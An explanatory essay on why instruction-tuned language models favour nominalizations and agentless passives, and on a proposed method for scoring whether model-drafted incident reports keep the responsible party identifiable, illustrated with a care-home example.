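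They also measured how uncertain Llama 2's predictions were as it processed abstracts by people and by ChatGPT. The base version's score was about the same for both (1.62 and 1.63), but the chat version's was lower for ChatGPT's abstracts (0.89) than for people's (1.05). Tuning had apparently moved Llama toward ChatGPT's style, though the scores don't show which features of that style mattered. When 201 people in India chose between abstracts with and without the 21 words, they showed no clear preference.

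In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) found a slight preference for the words that a tuned model overuses. They had the base and tuned versions of a small Llama 3.2 model continue the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts, and listed the words that the tuned version used more than the base version. They then had the tuned model write many new abstracts from the same sets of keywords, and chose 30 pairs of similar length but with very different amounts of this vocabulary. They recruited 400 participants, mostly in Africa, because AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries. In the 4,039 choices that passed quality checks, participants picked the abstract with more of the tuned model's vocabulary 52.4 percent of the time.

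That is a slim margin, but training can magnify it. Developers usually reward a model for good answers and penalize it for drifting away from its starting version. Clark and colleagues give a formula for where such training ends up if it runs to its optimum. For two wordings of the same answer, it comes to:

new odds = old odds × e^(d/β)

Here d is the difference in reward between the wordings, and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting. Under the usual assumption about how choices reflect rewards, a 52.4 percent preference means that d is the logarithm of 52.4/47.6, or about 0.1. The odds of the preferred wording then rise by a factor of about 2.6 if β is 0.1, and about 11 if β is 0.04. This is only an illustration, because the participants were choosing between whole abstracts and real training may stop short of the optimum. But it shows that a preference too slight for raters to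 notice could double a model's rate of nominalizations.

It is unclear whether they have that preference. Two of the five words that increased most in the tuned Llama were nominalizations: "reliance", which rose from 1.2 to 40.1 per million words, and "generalizability", which rose from 2.4 to 78.5. The other three were "nuanced", "nuance" as a verb, and "firstly", so the tuned model wasn't simply favouring nouns. The two nominalizations together add about 0.1 per thousand words, while tuning added eight or nine nominalizations per thousand in the texts that Reinhart and colleagues collected, so a few fashionable words can't account for the increase.

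In *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias*, Ming, Hernandez and Juzek (2026) compared human, base and tuned text across six model families. They found a shift toward words from French and Latin, which they interpret as a move toward a "language of prestige". This fits the idea that raters reward formal prose. However, many nominalizations come from French or Latin, so the shift may partly be the same increase in nominalizations, counted differently.

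Comparing base and tuned models also can't show whether a difference comes from the raters' choices or from the examples that the models imitated first. Juzek and Ward think the ratings are the more likely cause, because they know of no evidence that the other stages lead to overused words, although few people have looked for it. Milička and colleagues also warn that developers may have trained recent base models on text from other language models, in which case the comparison would understate the effect of tuning.

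Researchers could test directly whether raters prefer noun-heavy prose by writing two versions of each answer, one that uses verbs and names the agent ("Marsh cut the night staff") and one that uses nominalizations ("the reduction in night staffing"). They would keep the length and content as close as possible and ask raters which version is better. The published studies haven't done this.

### Rewards for short answers

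Clark and colleagues propose a different cause. Developers increasingly train models on mathematics and code, where a program checks the answer and nobody has to understand the explanation. If there is also a limit on length, the models may learn to pack more information into fewer words.

Nominalizations can save words. "Helen Marsh cut the night staff, and this delayed help" has ten words, and "The reduction in night staffing delayed help" has seven. Dropping the "by" phrase from "The night staff was cut by Helen Marsh" shortens it from eight words to five. But "Marsh cut the night staff" also has five, so the agentless passive is shorter than the active only if the agent's name or title is longer than one word. Some nominalizations add words, as in "Marsh carried out a reduction in night staffing". A pressure for brevity would therefore favour nominalizations mainly where they replace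 a whole clause.

In their second experiment, Clark and colleagues tested whether a length penalty changes a model's grammar. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small tuned model, to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. One description listed the event "mail", the agent "he", the recipient "the kids" and the object "a book".

The model wrote 16 sentences for each description. A sentence earned one point if it was in the right format and put every listed phrase in its proper role. Every sentence also lost 0, 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1 points per token, depending on the run. The researchers ran each of these four settings three times with a penalty for drifting from the original model and three times without it, for a total of 24 training runs.

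The model could word each event in two ways, and in most cases one was a token or two shorter. In training, the researchers used the first three pairs in the table below and a control pair of equal length, "picked up the book" and "picked the book up". They kept the other six pairs in the table for testing.

| Shorter wording | Longer wording | Used in training? | Did the length penalty favour the shorter one? |
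|---|---|---|---|
| gave his wife a gift | gave a gift to his wife | Yes | Yes |
| the book the professor wrote | the book that the professor wrote | Yes | Yes |
| knew the answer was wrong | knew that the answer was wrong | Yes | Yes |
| so we could follow along | so that we could follow along | No | Yes |
| sure the door was locked | sure that the door was locked | No | Yes |
| the old house's roof | the roof of the old house | No | Only without the drift penalty |
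| all the cookies | all of the cookies | No | The model already preferred it |
| to catch the train | in order to catch the train | No | No |
| a falling branch hit it | it was hit by a falling branch | No | No |

Without the drift penalty, even the smallest length penalty made the model leave out "that" more than 98 percent of the time in the two trained pairs where it was optional. People vary more and tend to include "that" when the words after it are harder to predict. With the drift penalty, the change was more gradual, as the formula implies. At a β of 0.04, saving one token multiplies the odds of the shorter wording by about 1.3 when the length penalty is 0.01, and by about 12 when it is 0.1.

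The preference spread to new constructions, but mostly to ones that also had an optional "that". The model may have learned to omit "that" rather than to be brief in general. It didn't learn to shorten "in order to", so it seems less likely that the same pressure would teach a model to replace clauses with nominalizations. A large model with far more training on many tasks might generalize further, but this experiment can't show that.

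The last pair is the only one with a passive, and it doesn't involve agent deletion, because both wordings say what did the hitting. The length penalty had no effect on this pair, although the active version usually saved two tokens. The training also couldn't have taught the model to leave out an agent, because a correct sentence had to include every phrase in the description. If the description listed Marsh as the agent, "The night staff was cut" would have earned no point. Researchers could remove that requirement and see whether the model leaves Marsh out as the length penalty rises.

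Timing is another problem for this explanation. In their summary of training methods, Nieth and colleagues report that Meta tuned Llama 3.1 and 3.3 on examples and preferences, with no mention of rewards for answers that a program can check. Clark and colleagues themselves note that training on human ratings has tended to reward longer answers. So a pressure for brevity probably didn't cause the extra nominalizations in Llama 3, though it may have added to them in later models.

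### Examples, model families and secret recipes

A model may also pick up nominalizations from the texts it is trained to imitate. People often ask chatbots for explanations, advice and summaries, and they tend to use more nominalizations when writing these than in conversation. A model trained mainly on such tasks may carry the style over to a story or a chat. That would explain why Reinhart and colleagues found noun-heavy prose even when the prompt called for informal writing.

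Nieth and colleagues offer three hypotheses about what shapes a model's style. The first is that training on other models' output doesn't necessarily make the style less human. The developers of the Qwen models used synthetic text and had the models learn from a larger "teacher" model. The developers of Apertus did neither, yet Qwen and Apertus were both among the models whose prose was closest to human writing.

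They also suggest that each model family has its own style. Models from the same family resembled each other even when they differed greatly in size, and the Gemma models stood apart from the rest. The cause could be the data, the tuning or some technical choice, but the comparison doesn't show which.

Their remaining hypothesis is that more instruction tuning moves a model further from human style. Apertus's developers tuned it on about 4 million examples, while Meta used over 10 million for Llama 3.3. Apertus was closer to human writing in every register except conversation. But this compares only two models, which also differ in their training text, their method of learning from preferences and several other respects. The comparison also concerns overall style, so it is weak evidence on whether extra tuning adds nominalizations in particular.

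Better evidence would require training the same model several times and changing one stage each time. Outsiders can rarely do that, because companies don't release the examples, the ratings or the instructions they gave to raters. Even for downloadable models, Nieth and colleagues put question marks in their summary, and they could describe Qwen's training text only as coming from "various domains" plus synthetic data. They recommend Apertus for future work because its developers have published much more about how they made it. Such work could show where Apertus's style comes from, but it wouldn't explain GPT-4o's.

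### Fine-tuning on real tweets

Whatever its origin, the style is easy to change. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) further trained four tuned models on either 800 or 2,000 real tweets, each paired with a request describing its topic and the author's opinion. Training took between ten minutes and about three hours and cost between 3 cents and $26. The researchers then compared the models' tweets with 11,000 human ones on subjects such as Brexit and climate change.

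Before this training, GPT-4o wrote longer tweets than people did and used far more emojis. Afterwards, most of the differences were negligible, and the models began to swear about as often as people. People who tried to tell the fine-tuned GPT-4o's tweets from human ones were right only 54 percent of the time.

The improvement in nominalizations is less clear than it first appears. Dawkins and colleagues measured each difference on a scale from −1 to 1 and treated anything below 0.1 as no effect. A score of 0.27 means that, in random pairs of one model tweet and one human tweet, the model's tweet has the higher rate 27 percentage points more often than the human's does. The scores fell from 0.27 to 0.05 for Llama 3 8B, from 0.28 to 0.07 for Llama 3.2 1B, from 0.17 to 0.03 for GPT-4o Mini and from 0.11 to 0.05 for GPT-4o.

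The average rates changed less. Llama 3 8B's rate fell from about 40 percent above the human average to about 20 percent above it, while GPT-4o's started slightly above the average and didn't fall. The scores may have dropped partly because the tweets got shorter. Many human tweets probably contain no nominalizations, so a longer tweet can outrank them just by including one.

So a few hundred examples can remove most of a chatbot's recognizable style, which suggests that the style is a default rather than a limit on what the model can write. This doesn't show what created the default, since examples could undo a habit even if raters caused it. Tweets are also weak evidence about incident reports. A care home that fine-tuned a model on its old reports would get prose closer to its managers' own, including the passive voice if they usually wrote "the night staff was cut".

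### Would the same causes reduce passives?

None of these explanations easily accounts for GPT-4o's low rate of agentless passives. A preference for formal prose would, if anything, predict more of them, since the published statisticians in Colando and colleagues' study used more of them than the students did. The shift toward words from French and Latin doesn't predict a change in either direction.

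The people who rated responses or wrote examples may have learned at school to avoid the passive. That would reduce passives both with and without a "by" phrase, as in GPT-4o. But Meta also tuned Llama 3 on people's preferences, and the model's rate of agentless passives stayed close to the human rate. For this explanation to hold, the aversion would have to be stronger among the people who trained GPT-4o, and OpenAI hasn't published the ratings that would show whether it was. Dawkins and colleagues don't report figures for passives, so their results can't be used to test the explanation.

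GPT-4o left the agent out of about the same share of its passives as people did, though a pressure for brevity should have made it drop "by" phrases more often. Brevity does fit GPT-4o's heavy use of participles after nouns, because "the carers removed from the night shift" is two words shorter than "the carers who were removed from the night shift". But the tuned Llama models used that form less than people did.

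The two habits probably have separate causes. If one preference controlled both, tuning should have changed Llama 3's passives much more than it did.

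## When an omission counts as losing the responsible party

When a model writes "the night staff was cut" in a report on a resident's fall, it may have left out the person responsible, Helen Marsh, or its source notes may not have identified her. To tell which, a researcher has to compare the draft with the notes and with a better draft that someone could have written from them.

Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, define erasure in a way that requires both comparisons. Erasure is the harm that a language system does when it leaves out or plays down people, languages or histories. Earlier definitions were often very broad, such as a lack of adequate representation of a social group, or fitted only one kind of system. Liu and colleagues instead list six things that anyone alleging erasure must specify.

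### The six components

They define erasure as the de-emphasis of a target in an object of analysis, such as a generated text, that ought to reflect some base knowledge. The text must also compare badly with an alternative that does less to reproduce background conditions, meaning social, historical or past patterns that the researcher considers undesirable to repeat.

The table applies the components to their main example, a summary of a news article about a police shooting, and to the care home.

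| Component | Police summary | Care-home report |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The officers' part in the killing | Marsh's decision to cut the night staff |
| Object of analysis | The generated summary | The model's draft |
| Background conditions | News coverage that plays down police violence | Institutions that keep families from learning who decided what |
| Base knowledge | The news article | The user's notes |
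| Alternative | "police officers shot and killed him" | "Helen Marsh cut the night staff from four to two" |
| De-emphasis | "He then died in an officer-involved shooting" obscures who shot him | "Night staffing fell" omits Marsh and her decision |

In the police example, a researcher starts by feeling that the summary is inappropriate. They draft a better sentence and realize that they expect any such summary to describe correctly what the officers did. They then have to show that the difference between the two versions matters, so they look at research on the media and find critics who say that news organizations play down the police's use of deadly force. A researcher who already knew of this criticism could start with it and write the better sentence afterwards.

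Liu and colleagues suggest looking for the passive voice here. That would miss "died", which is active, but comparing the two sentences shows that the officers are missing regardless of the grammar.

The contents of the article matter more, because a draft can't lose an agent whom its source never identified. If the article said only that a man had died in an officer-involved shooting, the system couldn't have identified who fired. Liu and colleagues make the same point about nationality, which a summary can't erase if the original documents never mentioned it. The loss may have happened earlier, perhaps in a press release. According to *Quantifying Media Representation Dynamics Across 25 Years of News Reporting* (2026), Walby and Alabi examined 85 press releases from Canadian police and found that euphemism, passives and a shortage of information helped protect the departments' reputations.

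In most research on erasure, the people a text leaves out are also the people it harms. In the care-home case, the report leaves out Marsh, who may be glad of it. The omission harms the resident and her family, who can't question a decision if they don't know who made it. The definition allows for this. Liu and colleagues give the example of accounts that omit colonial states and thereby harm Indigenous communities, not the states.

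The background conditions are the most open to dispute. For the care home, one could cite the families of people who died in the 1989 Hillsborough stadium disaster. The Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) quote a prime minister's apology for their "indefensible wait to get to the truth". A manager might reply that one small home has no such history. That dispute is about how much the omission matters, which is separate from whether it occurred. A researcher can check from a single draft whether it failed to identify Marsh when the care home notes did.

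### A definition for responsible parties

The definition can be narrower for a report of harm. A draft loses the responsible party if it identifies them less precisely than its source does and an alternative would have identified them better. The alternative must be accurate and lawful, serve the same purpose and fit in roughly the same space. The researcher judges the whole draft, so a backgrounded agent isn't lost if readers can still connect them with the act.

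An alternative is "feasible" if a competent writer with the same notes could have written it, even if the model couldn't. Liu and colleagues also allow alternatives that a system can't produce, such as a wider range of genders from software built to output only two. If a model could only write "night staffing fell", leaving out Marsh would still count as losing the responsible party.

A user's wishes don't make the alternative infeasible either. Otherwise a press officer could avoid the charge simply by requesting the omission.

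### From a name to nobody

Writers can identify Marsh more or less precisely:

| Degree | Wording | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Named person | Helen Marsh cut the night staff. | Which individual did it |
| Office | The director cut the night staff. | Which job to ask about |
| Organization | The care home cut the night staff. | Where to complain |
| Vague group | Those in charge cut the night staff. | That somebody had authority |
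| Nobody | The night staff was cut. | That somebody did it |

A job title can be at least as useful as a name. A stranger who reads only "Helen Marsh" may take her for a carer, while "the director" explains why she could cut the staff. If the home has since changed directors, the reader also needs to know when she held the job. "Helen Marsh, then the director" shows that she was director when the staff were cut.

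The degrees don't follow a strict order, because a writer can give an office without an organization. "The director of a care home" identifies the role of the person who made the decision, but not which director it was. That may be enough for a study of staffing, but it is useless to the resident's family.

*Janet Treharne Oakley v Information Commissioner* (The National Archives) concerns a woman who asked a council for an organizational chart of the staff who handle information requests. The council disclosed departments, job titles and the names of managers, but withheld the names of junior staff. A model that summarized this disclosure as "council staff handle requests" would lose the managers' names and the job titles, but not the junior staff's names, which were never in its source.

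### The person who acted and the person who decided

Suppose Marsh told a rota clerk to take two carers off the night shift. The sentence "The rota clerk removed two carers from the night shift" is true and active, and it identifies its agent by job title. But it omits Marsh and puts the blame on the clerk, who was following instructions. A researcher counting agent deletions would miss this omission.

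An account of a decision should identify the person who could have decided otherwise. It should also mention the clerk if they made a choice of their own, such as by removing the only carer trained to lift patients. If the trustees approved the cut, the account can say so in four words, "with the trustees' approval". If they only told Marsh to save money, it should say that they set the target and she chose to cut the night shift.

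A bill on public officials' duty to be candid, often called the Hillsborough Law, treats subordinates in a similar way (UK Parliament, 2026, House of Lords version dated 21 October). One of its new offences covers serious cases of misleading the public. The Ministry of Justice explains that a junior employee's conduct is less likely to count as seriously improper if a manager directed it, and gives the example of a hospital's chief executive who tells staff to lie to the press. If an organization commits the offence, directors who consented to or connived at it are also liable. These provisions concern deception rather than staffing, but they look beyond the person who carried out the order for the same reason.

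The account can stop at the trustees, because they made the decision it describes. A report on why care homes are short of money would also need to cover the councils that pay the homes' fees and the ministers who fund the councils.

Some wordings identify the agent but present something about the affected person as the cause. Liu and colleagues cite Hamilton's criticism of an Airbnb statement about travellers whom hosts had turned away "because of the color of their skin". Hamilton asked whether the real reason wasn't the hosts' racism. A care-home report could shift the cause in the same way by saying that a resident lay unattended because she hadn't rung for help.

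### Unknown agents and wrong ones

Sometimes nobody knows who acted. After an explosion at the al-Ahli Arab hospital in Gaza City in October 2023, *The New York Times* ran the headline "Israeli Airstrike Hits Gaza Hospital, Killing 500, Palestinian Health Ministry Says". When Israel disputed this, the paper changed it to "Israel and Palestinians Blame Each Other for Blast at Gaza Hospital That Killed Hundreds". The first headline had attributed the claim to the ministry, but the editors later admitted that their early coverage had relied too heavily on claims by Hamas and hadn't made clear that those claims couldn't immediately be verified (Poynter, 2023). Later evidence, including a visual analysis by the Associated Press, supported Israel's account that a rocket fired from Gaza had broken up in the air.

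Waiting for certainty also has a drawback, because whoever controls the evidence can stay out of the news for as long as they withhold it. Review of Journalism's *The Not-So-Subtle Price of Writing in the Passive Voice* argues that vague headlines have obscured Israeli violence, and objects to the Reuters headline "Reuters journalist killed in Lebanon in missile fire from the direction of Israel". Whether this headline lost the agent depends on what the editors knew when they published it. If they knew only where the missile came from, they told readers as much as they could.

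When the responsible person is unknown, it is usually best to say so. "The records don't show who approved the cut" lets readers know there is someone to look for, while "the night staff was cut" could mean that the writer knows who did it and isn't saying. If the source reports a dispute over who acted, a summary should include it.

Language models also make the opposite mistake of naming an agent the evidence doesn't support. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) describes a journalist who asked ChatGPT to summarize the complaint in a real lawsuit about firearms. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT invented an allegation that the radio host Mark Walters had been involved in embezzlement.

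In another case, the wrong name came from the source. A *Sydney Morning Herald* designer illustrated a 2025 story about Cheryl Grimmer, a three-year-old who disappeared in 1970, and the newspaper credited the designer as usual. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), Google's AI summary then described the designer as the alleged murderer. The source has to connect the named person with the act, not just contain the name.

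Liu and colleagues count adding false information as one way to erase something, and a false name can hide the real agent. Naming the wrong agent is usually worse than naming nobody, because it also harms an innocent person, and readers who believe the false name have little reason to keep looking for the real agent.

A test that penalized only omissions would reward a model for guessing who was responsible. If the notes say that "the home cut the night staff" and the model names Marsh because she was the director, it may well be right, but the trustees could have overruled her.

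### Accusations, privacy and defamation

In England and Wales, an inquest establishes who died and when, where and how. Under the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009*, the coroner or jury may not word their determination so that it appears to decide a named person's criminal liability, or any question of civil liability. In 2016, new inquests into the Hillsborough deaths reached a conclusion of "unlawful killing" for every victim, but they could not convict anyone. The restriction protects people who haven't had a trial, but it can also leave a family knowing that someone unlawfully killed their relative without knowing whom a court would hold responsible.

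A writer can often name a person under investigation fairly by separating what she did from whether she was at fault. If Marsh admits that she cut the night staff but denies that she was negligent, the writer can safely say "Marsh cut the night staff" before any trial, but not "Marsh's negligence injured the resident." If she disputes the act, the writer can say who accuses her of it. A model that removes her name only because she is under investigation omits more than fairness requires.

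Privacy can be a better reason to omit a name, especially a junior employee's. Strangers might harass a carer named in an online report, even if the carer had no say in the staffing. *Requests for personal data about public authority employees* (2020), guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, includes names in documents among the employee information that a public body may have to consider. An older news item from the law firm Pinsent Masons reports the regulator's view that organizations can generally justify disclosing more about senior staff than junior staff, and cites the public's need for transparency about what public bodies decide and do. These rules are about requests to public bodies and needn't apply to a private home's own report, but the distinction by seniority is sensible because senior people make more of the decisions that readers need to question.

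A writer who can't name Marsh can often use her title. But a home has only one director, so anyone who knows the home will know who "the director" is. A writer who has to keep her anonymous may also have to leave out the home's name.

Fear of a defamation claim seldom justifies hiding facts that the evidence supports, though it is a reason to check them. Still, a true statement can be expensive to defend, so a cautious lawyer may want the name removed. Developers now have a similar incentive. UTS reports that a Munich court, in a preliminary ruling, held Google directly responsible for AI summaries that falsely linked two publishers to scams. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements rather than as a list of other people's pages. Google says it will appeal. If such rulings stand, a developer could reduce its risk by checking attributions more carefully or, more cheaply, by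 training models to name fewer people.

### Keeping the victim as the topic

The passive gives prominence to the people affected by an action, as The Conversation explains. It therefore suits a letter to the injured resident's family, who care more about her than about the rota, but that is a poor reason to leave Marsh out of the whole letter.

The Conversation quotes a *Gulf News* headline, "16 Palestinians killed in clashes near Israel border". The word "clashes" leaves out who fired and suggests a fight between equals. If the reporter knew that Israeli troops had killed all 16, the headline could have been "16 Palestinians killed by Israeli troops near border", which has the same number of words and still puts the victims first.

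Even a short "by" phrase is sometimes unwelcome. A death notice or memorial speech needn't mention the killer, because people don't turn to either to find out who was responsible, and the family may not want the killer's name there. An incident report is different because people do read it to find out who was responsible.

### Blameless reviews

Engineers and health services often avoid blame on purpose. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter on how the company reviews failures in its computer systems, recommends looking for contributing causes "without indicting any individual or team". Reviewers assume that everyone meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. The chapter argues that people who expect punishment will hide problems that others could have fixed. Google credits its reviews with reducing outages but gives no figures.

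English law applies a similar principle to the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients. The *Health and Care Act 2022* bars its final reports from assessing blame or liability, and from naming people involved in an incident without their consent. HSSIB goes further and doesn't name healthcare organizations either, according to its *Information for NHS and healthcare staff*.

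NHS staff welcomed the move away from blaming individuals, according to people interviewed for HSSIB's *Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)*, a 2025 report on how hospitals and other services investigate incidents. But the interviewees were HSSIB's own investigators and teachers, so this is second-hand evidence from people who promote the approach. They also said that some local reports explained what had happened better than why.

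A blameless review still has to describe the decision. The Google chapter points out that these reviews are hard to write because the format clearly identifies the actions that led to the failure. In the care home, a reviewer could write that "the director cut the night staff from four to two because she had seen no record of falls at night". This explains the decision without condemning her, and suggests sending directors those records as a remedy. "Night staffing fell" is no kinder to Marsh, and nobody can learn from it how the home came to make the mistake.

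The strongest objection to a blameless style is that an institution can use it to protect its leaders. Assuming good intentions is harder to justify for a director who ignored two warnings to save money than for a tired nurse. The Ministry of Justice's notes describe the remedy as a legal duty of candour, which would require officials to volunteer relevant information and assist inquiries without favouring their own position.

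The two principles can coexist if different documents serve different readers. HSSIB's *Sharing information* explains that care providers and registered managers have a duty to be open with people in their care, and that HSSIB checks whether healthcare organizations have met that duty, though it can't apportion blame. A home could therefore omit Marsh's name from a review for other homes and still tell the family what she decided. If a model copied the review's anonymous wording into the family's letter, the letter wouldn't tell them that Marsh made the decision.

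### Boards and software

When a board makes a decision, the board is the responsible party. "The trustees voted to cut the night staff" is accurate, and naming only the chair would make one vote look like the whole decision. If the trustees disagreed, a report can give the vote, or name the members who proposed the cut and pushed it through. Similarly, according to the Ministry of Justice's notes, prosecutors would have to bring a case against an unincorporated body, which has no legal identity separate from its members, in the body's name, though individual officers might still be liable.

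Software complicates this, because a program can produce an outcome that no employee chose. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1316* concerns a Google AI summary that reportedly included a false claim that the Canadian musician Ashley MacIsaac had been convicted of sexual offences. A venue cancelled his concert. The entry uses the label "Alleged" and lists "Google and Google AI Overviews" as having developed and deployed the system, so the product appears as one of its own developers. A separate machine-generated classification gives the main cause as "AI".

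A report can reasonably mention the software, since no Google employee wrote the sentence about MacIsaac and writing "Google accused him" would suggest that someone had. But a program can't apologize, pay damages or explain itself to a court. A better account would be that Google's software produced the false summary and the venue relied on that summary when it cancelled the concert. The database entry mentions the venue's decision in its description but lists "Event organizers" only among those harmed.

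In the care home, a scheduling program might have recommended two carers for the night shift. If Marsh approved the recommendation, she cut the staff on the program's advice. If the program changed the rota automatically, the report should name whoever allowed it to do that without approval, if the records show who that was.

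## How to test whether a draft keeps responsible parties identifiable

A researcher can test a model's draft by checking it against the material the model had to work from, such as a manager's notes or an interview transcript. That material shows whom the model could have named.

The test should use the model's unedited draft, because people may not correct it. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), people looking for faults in AI systems could have a model draft their reports, and they submitted 150 of the 160 model-drafted reports unedited. One of them admitted to not spending "much time actually thinking about it". Those reports were short, and a manager may take more care over a report of a resident's injury. A researcher who also has the final version can score both to see which responsible parties the manager restored.

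### Scoring a draft

The audit has four steps:

1. List every harmful act in the brief, with the responsible party beside it.
2. Look for each act in the draft, and mark it as retained or dropped.
3. For each retained act, record whether the draft names the responsible party in the same clause, names them elsewhere, or leaves them out ("absent").
4. Ask people to write drafts from the same brief, and score those in the same way.

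The researcher should finish the list of acts before reading any drafts, or the drafts will influence it. An act or a failure to act belongs on the list if it hurt someone or made harm more likely, and somebody could have decided otherwise. If the brief doesn't show who was responsible for an act, the act can't count toward the score, but the researcher should still check whether the draft has invented a responsible party.

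It isn't always obvious whether a draft retains an act. "Night staffing fell from four to two" gives the result of Marsh's decision without mentioning the decision. The act should count as retained. Otherwise, describing decisions as things that just happened would improve a draft's score.

The researcher should count a person as "named elsewhere" only if the draft connects that person to the act. Listing Marsh as the contact for questions isn't enough. A title such as "the director" counts, and so does a pronoun that clearly refers to her. "Management" is vaguer than the brief, and whether to accept it depends on what the readers need to know, which the researcher should also settle in advance. If the draft blames the wrong person, the researcher should count the responsible party as absent but report the case separately.

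### The identification rate

An act has an identifiable party if the draft names the responsible party either in the clause or elsewhere. The score for a draft is then:

identification rate = acts with an identifiable party ÷ acts retained

The researcher reports dropped acts separately, as a share of the acts in the brief, because a draft that omits most of them could still have a high identification rate. If the brief lists five acts and the draft includes only the staff cut, which it attributes to Marsh, the identification rate is 1/1, or 100 percent, but the share of dropped acts is 4/5, or 80 percent.

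Multiplying the identification rate by the share of acts retained gives the share of all acts in the brief that a reader can trace to someone. For this draft, that is 1/1 × 1/5, or 20 percent. The combined figure can't replace the other two, because drafts with different faults can get the same result. A draft that kept all five acts and named Marsh for only one would also get 20 percent, but its readers would know about four more harmful acts and couldn't tell whom to ask about them. The writer of a short summary may have good reason to drop an act, but seldom has good reason to keep the act and drop the person. If a draft retains no acts, the researcher should record its identification rate as undefined, not zero.

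### Two drafts of the care-home report

Suppose two models write up a brief that says Marsh did five things: she cut the night staff from four to two, stopped the hourly checks, postponed the repair of the call alarm, rejected a warning from the night nurse, and waited three days to tell the resident's family about the fall.

Draft A:

> In March, Helen Marsh, the director, took three steps to save money. The night staff was cut from four to two, the hourly checks were stopped, and the repair of the call alarm was postponed. She also rejected a warning from the night nurse. After the fall, she waited three days to tell the resident's family.

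Draft B:

> Night staffing fell from four to two. The hourly checks stopped, and budget pressures delayed the repair of the call alarm. The rejection of the night nurse's warning left the new rota in place. After the fall, Helen Marsh, the director, waited three days to tell the resident's family.

| Act in the brief | Marsh in Draft A | Marsh in Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the night staff | Named elsewhere | Absent |
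| Stopped the hourly checks | Named elsewhere | Absent |
| Postponed the alarm repair | Named elsewhere | Absent |
| Rejected the nurse's warning | Named in the clause | Absent |
| Waited to tell the family | Named in the clause | Named in the clause |
| **Identification rate** | **5/5** | **1/5** |
| **Agentless passives** | **3** | **0** |

Both drafts retain all five acts. Draft B has no passives, so an editor who counted them would prefer it. However, its readers can trace only one act to Marsh. They might guess that the director was responsible for the rest, but the trustees could equally have ordered the cuts and told her to ignore the nurse.

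Without its first sentence, Draft A would not name an agent for any of its three passives, and "she" would refer to nobody. The identification rate would fall from 5/5 to 0/5, even though the number of passives would still be three.

The score also depends on the rule about retained acts. A stricter scorer might decide that "night staffing fell" and "the hourly checks stopped" don't report anything Marsh did, and mark both acts as dropped. Draft B would then score 1/3 instead of 1/5, with two dropped acts. It would still rank second, but this choice could change the ranking if the drafts' scores were closer.

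### Comparing models with people

An identification rate of 60 percent is hard to interpret alone, because human writers leave people out too. If experienced managers score 90 percent on the same briefs, the model is leaving out people they would have named. If the managers score 40 percent, the model does better than they do, though perhaps still not well enough for the resident's family.

For a fair comparison, the human writers need the same instructions, length limit and intended readers as the model. They should be people who write such reports at work. Students who have never written one might name Marsh because they don't know that a cautious manager would avoid doing so. The researcher should mix the drafts together and remove anything that reveals whether a person or a model wrote them, such as a chatbot's bullet points.

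A model can write a different draft each time it gets the same brief, so one draft per brief isn't enough. The scores within a draft also aren't independent, because a single sentence can determine several of them, as in Draft A. Fifty acts from ten briefs are therefore weaker evidence than fifty acts from fifty briefs. It is safer to calculate the difference between the model's average rate and the human average for each brief, average those differences, and use the number of briefs as the sample size.

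Two people should score at least some of the drafts independently. They will sometimes agree by chance, so researchers often report kappa, which is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most agreement beyond chance that was possible. If two scorers agree on 90 percent of acts and chance alone would give 60 percent, kappa is (90 − 60)/(100 − 60), or 0.75. For comparison, *Quantifying Media Representation Dynamics Across 25 Years of News Reporting* reports a kappa of about 0.79 for labelling paragraphs by whether they gave an official's view, a civilian's view or just context. One researcher labelled 2,158 paragraphs from 100 Canadian news articles, and a second relabelled 15 of the articles to measure agreement.

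Scorers who have read the brief know that Marsh cut the staff, so they may think the draft makes this clear when it doesn't. It would be better to give the draft to people who haven't seen the brief and ask them who, if anyone, was responsible for each change according to the draft. Someone else can then compare their answers with the list. As in Lingle's study, this measures only whether readers can identify Marsh when asked.

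### Letters and apologies

Some letters report only one harmful act, such as refusing an insurance claim. If the reader only needs to know which company refused the claim, "Your claim was declined" scores as "named elsewhere" because the letterhead names the company. A claimant who wants to appeal may also need to know which office made the decision. If the letter doesn't name that office, the responsible party scores as "absent".

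Signatures can mislead a scorer, because the person who signs a letter may not have made the decision it reports. A personnel officer may sign a dismissal letter when a head of department decided on the dismissal. If Marsh signs an apology that reads "The night staff was cut, and I am sorry for the distress this caused", readers know who is sorry but not who made the cut. "I cut the night staff, and I am sorry" identifies Marsh as the person who made it, because the signature shows who "I" is.

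### Programs that count constructions

Scoring by hand is slow, so researchers with thousands of drafts will want a program to do some of it. The obvious candidates are the taggers that count Biber features, including agentless passives. Alkiek, Zhu and colleagues developed one called BiberPlus, which parses the text and then applies handwritten rules to label 96 features. In *Neurobiber* (2025), they also trained a neural network to do the same job up to 56 times as fast as an older tagger.

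The network matches BiberPlus's labels for agentless passives with an F1 score of 0.986 out of 1. F1 combines the share of the network's findings that are right with the share of true cases it finds. BiberPlus's labels count as the true cases here, so the score measures how well the network imitates BiberPlus's rules, and repeating a rule's mistake raises the score. The network also predicts only whether a feature occurs in a stretch of text, usually about 100 words, and not how often, so it would treat the three passives in Draft A as it would treat one.

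Even a perfect tagger would rank Drafts A and B the wrong way round.

Poudyal (2026) used simpler rules in *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?* to study whom researchers present as acting and as responsible in the titles and abstracts of 366 papers about generative AI in higher education. A program looked for a form of "be" followed by a past participle and found 800 passives, 780 of them without an agent. It also found 1,152 nominalizations related to responsibility, such as "governance" and "verification", and 241 phrases such as "the study demonstrates", in which a document stands for its authors.

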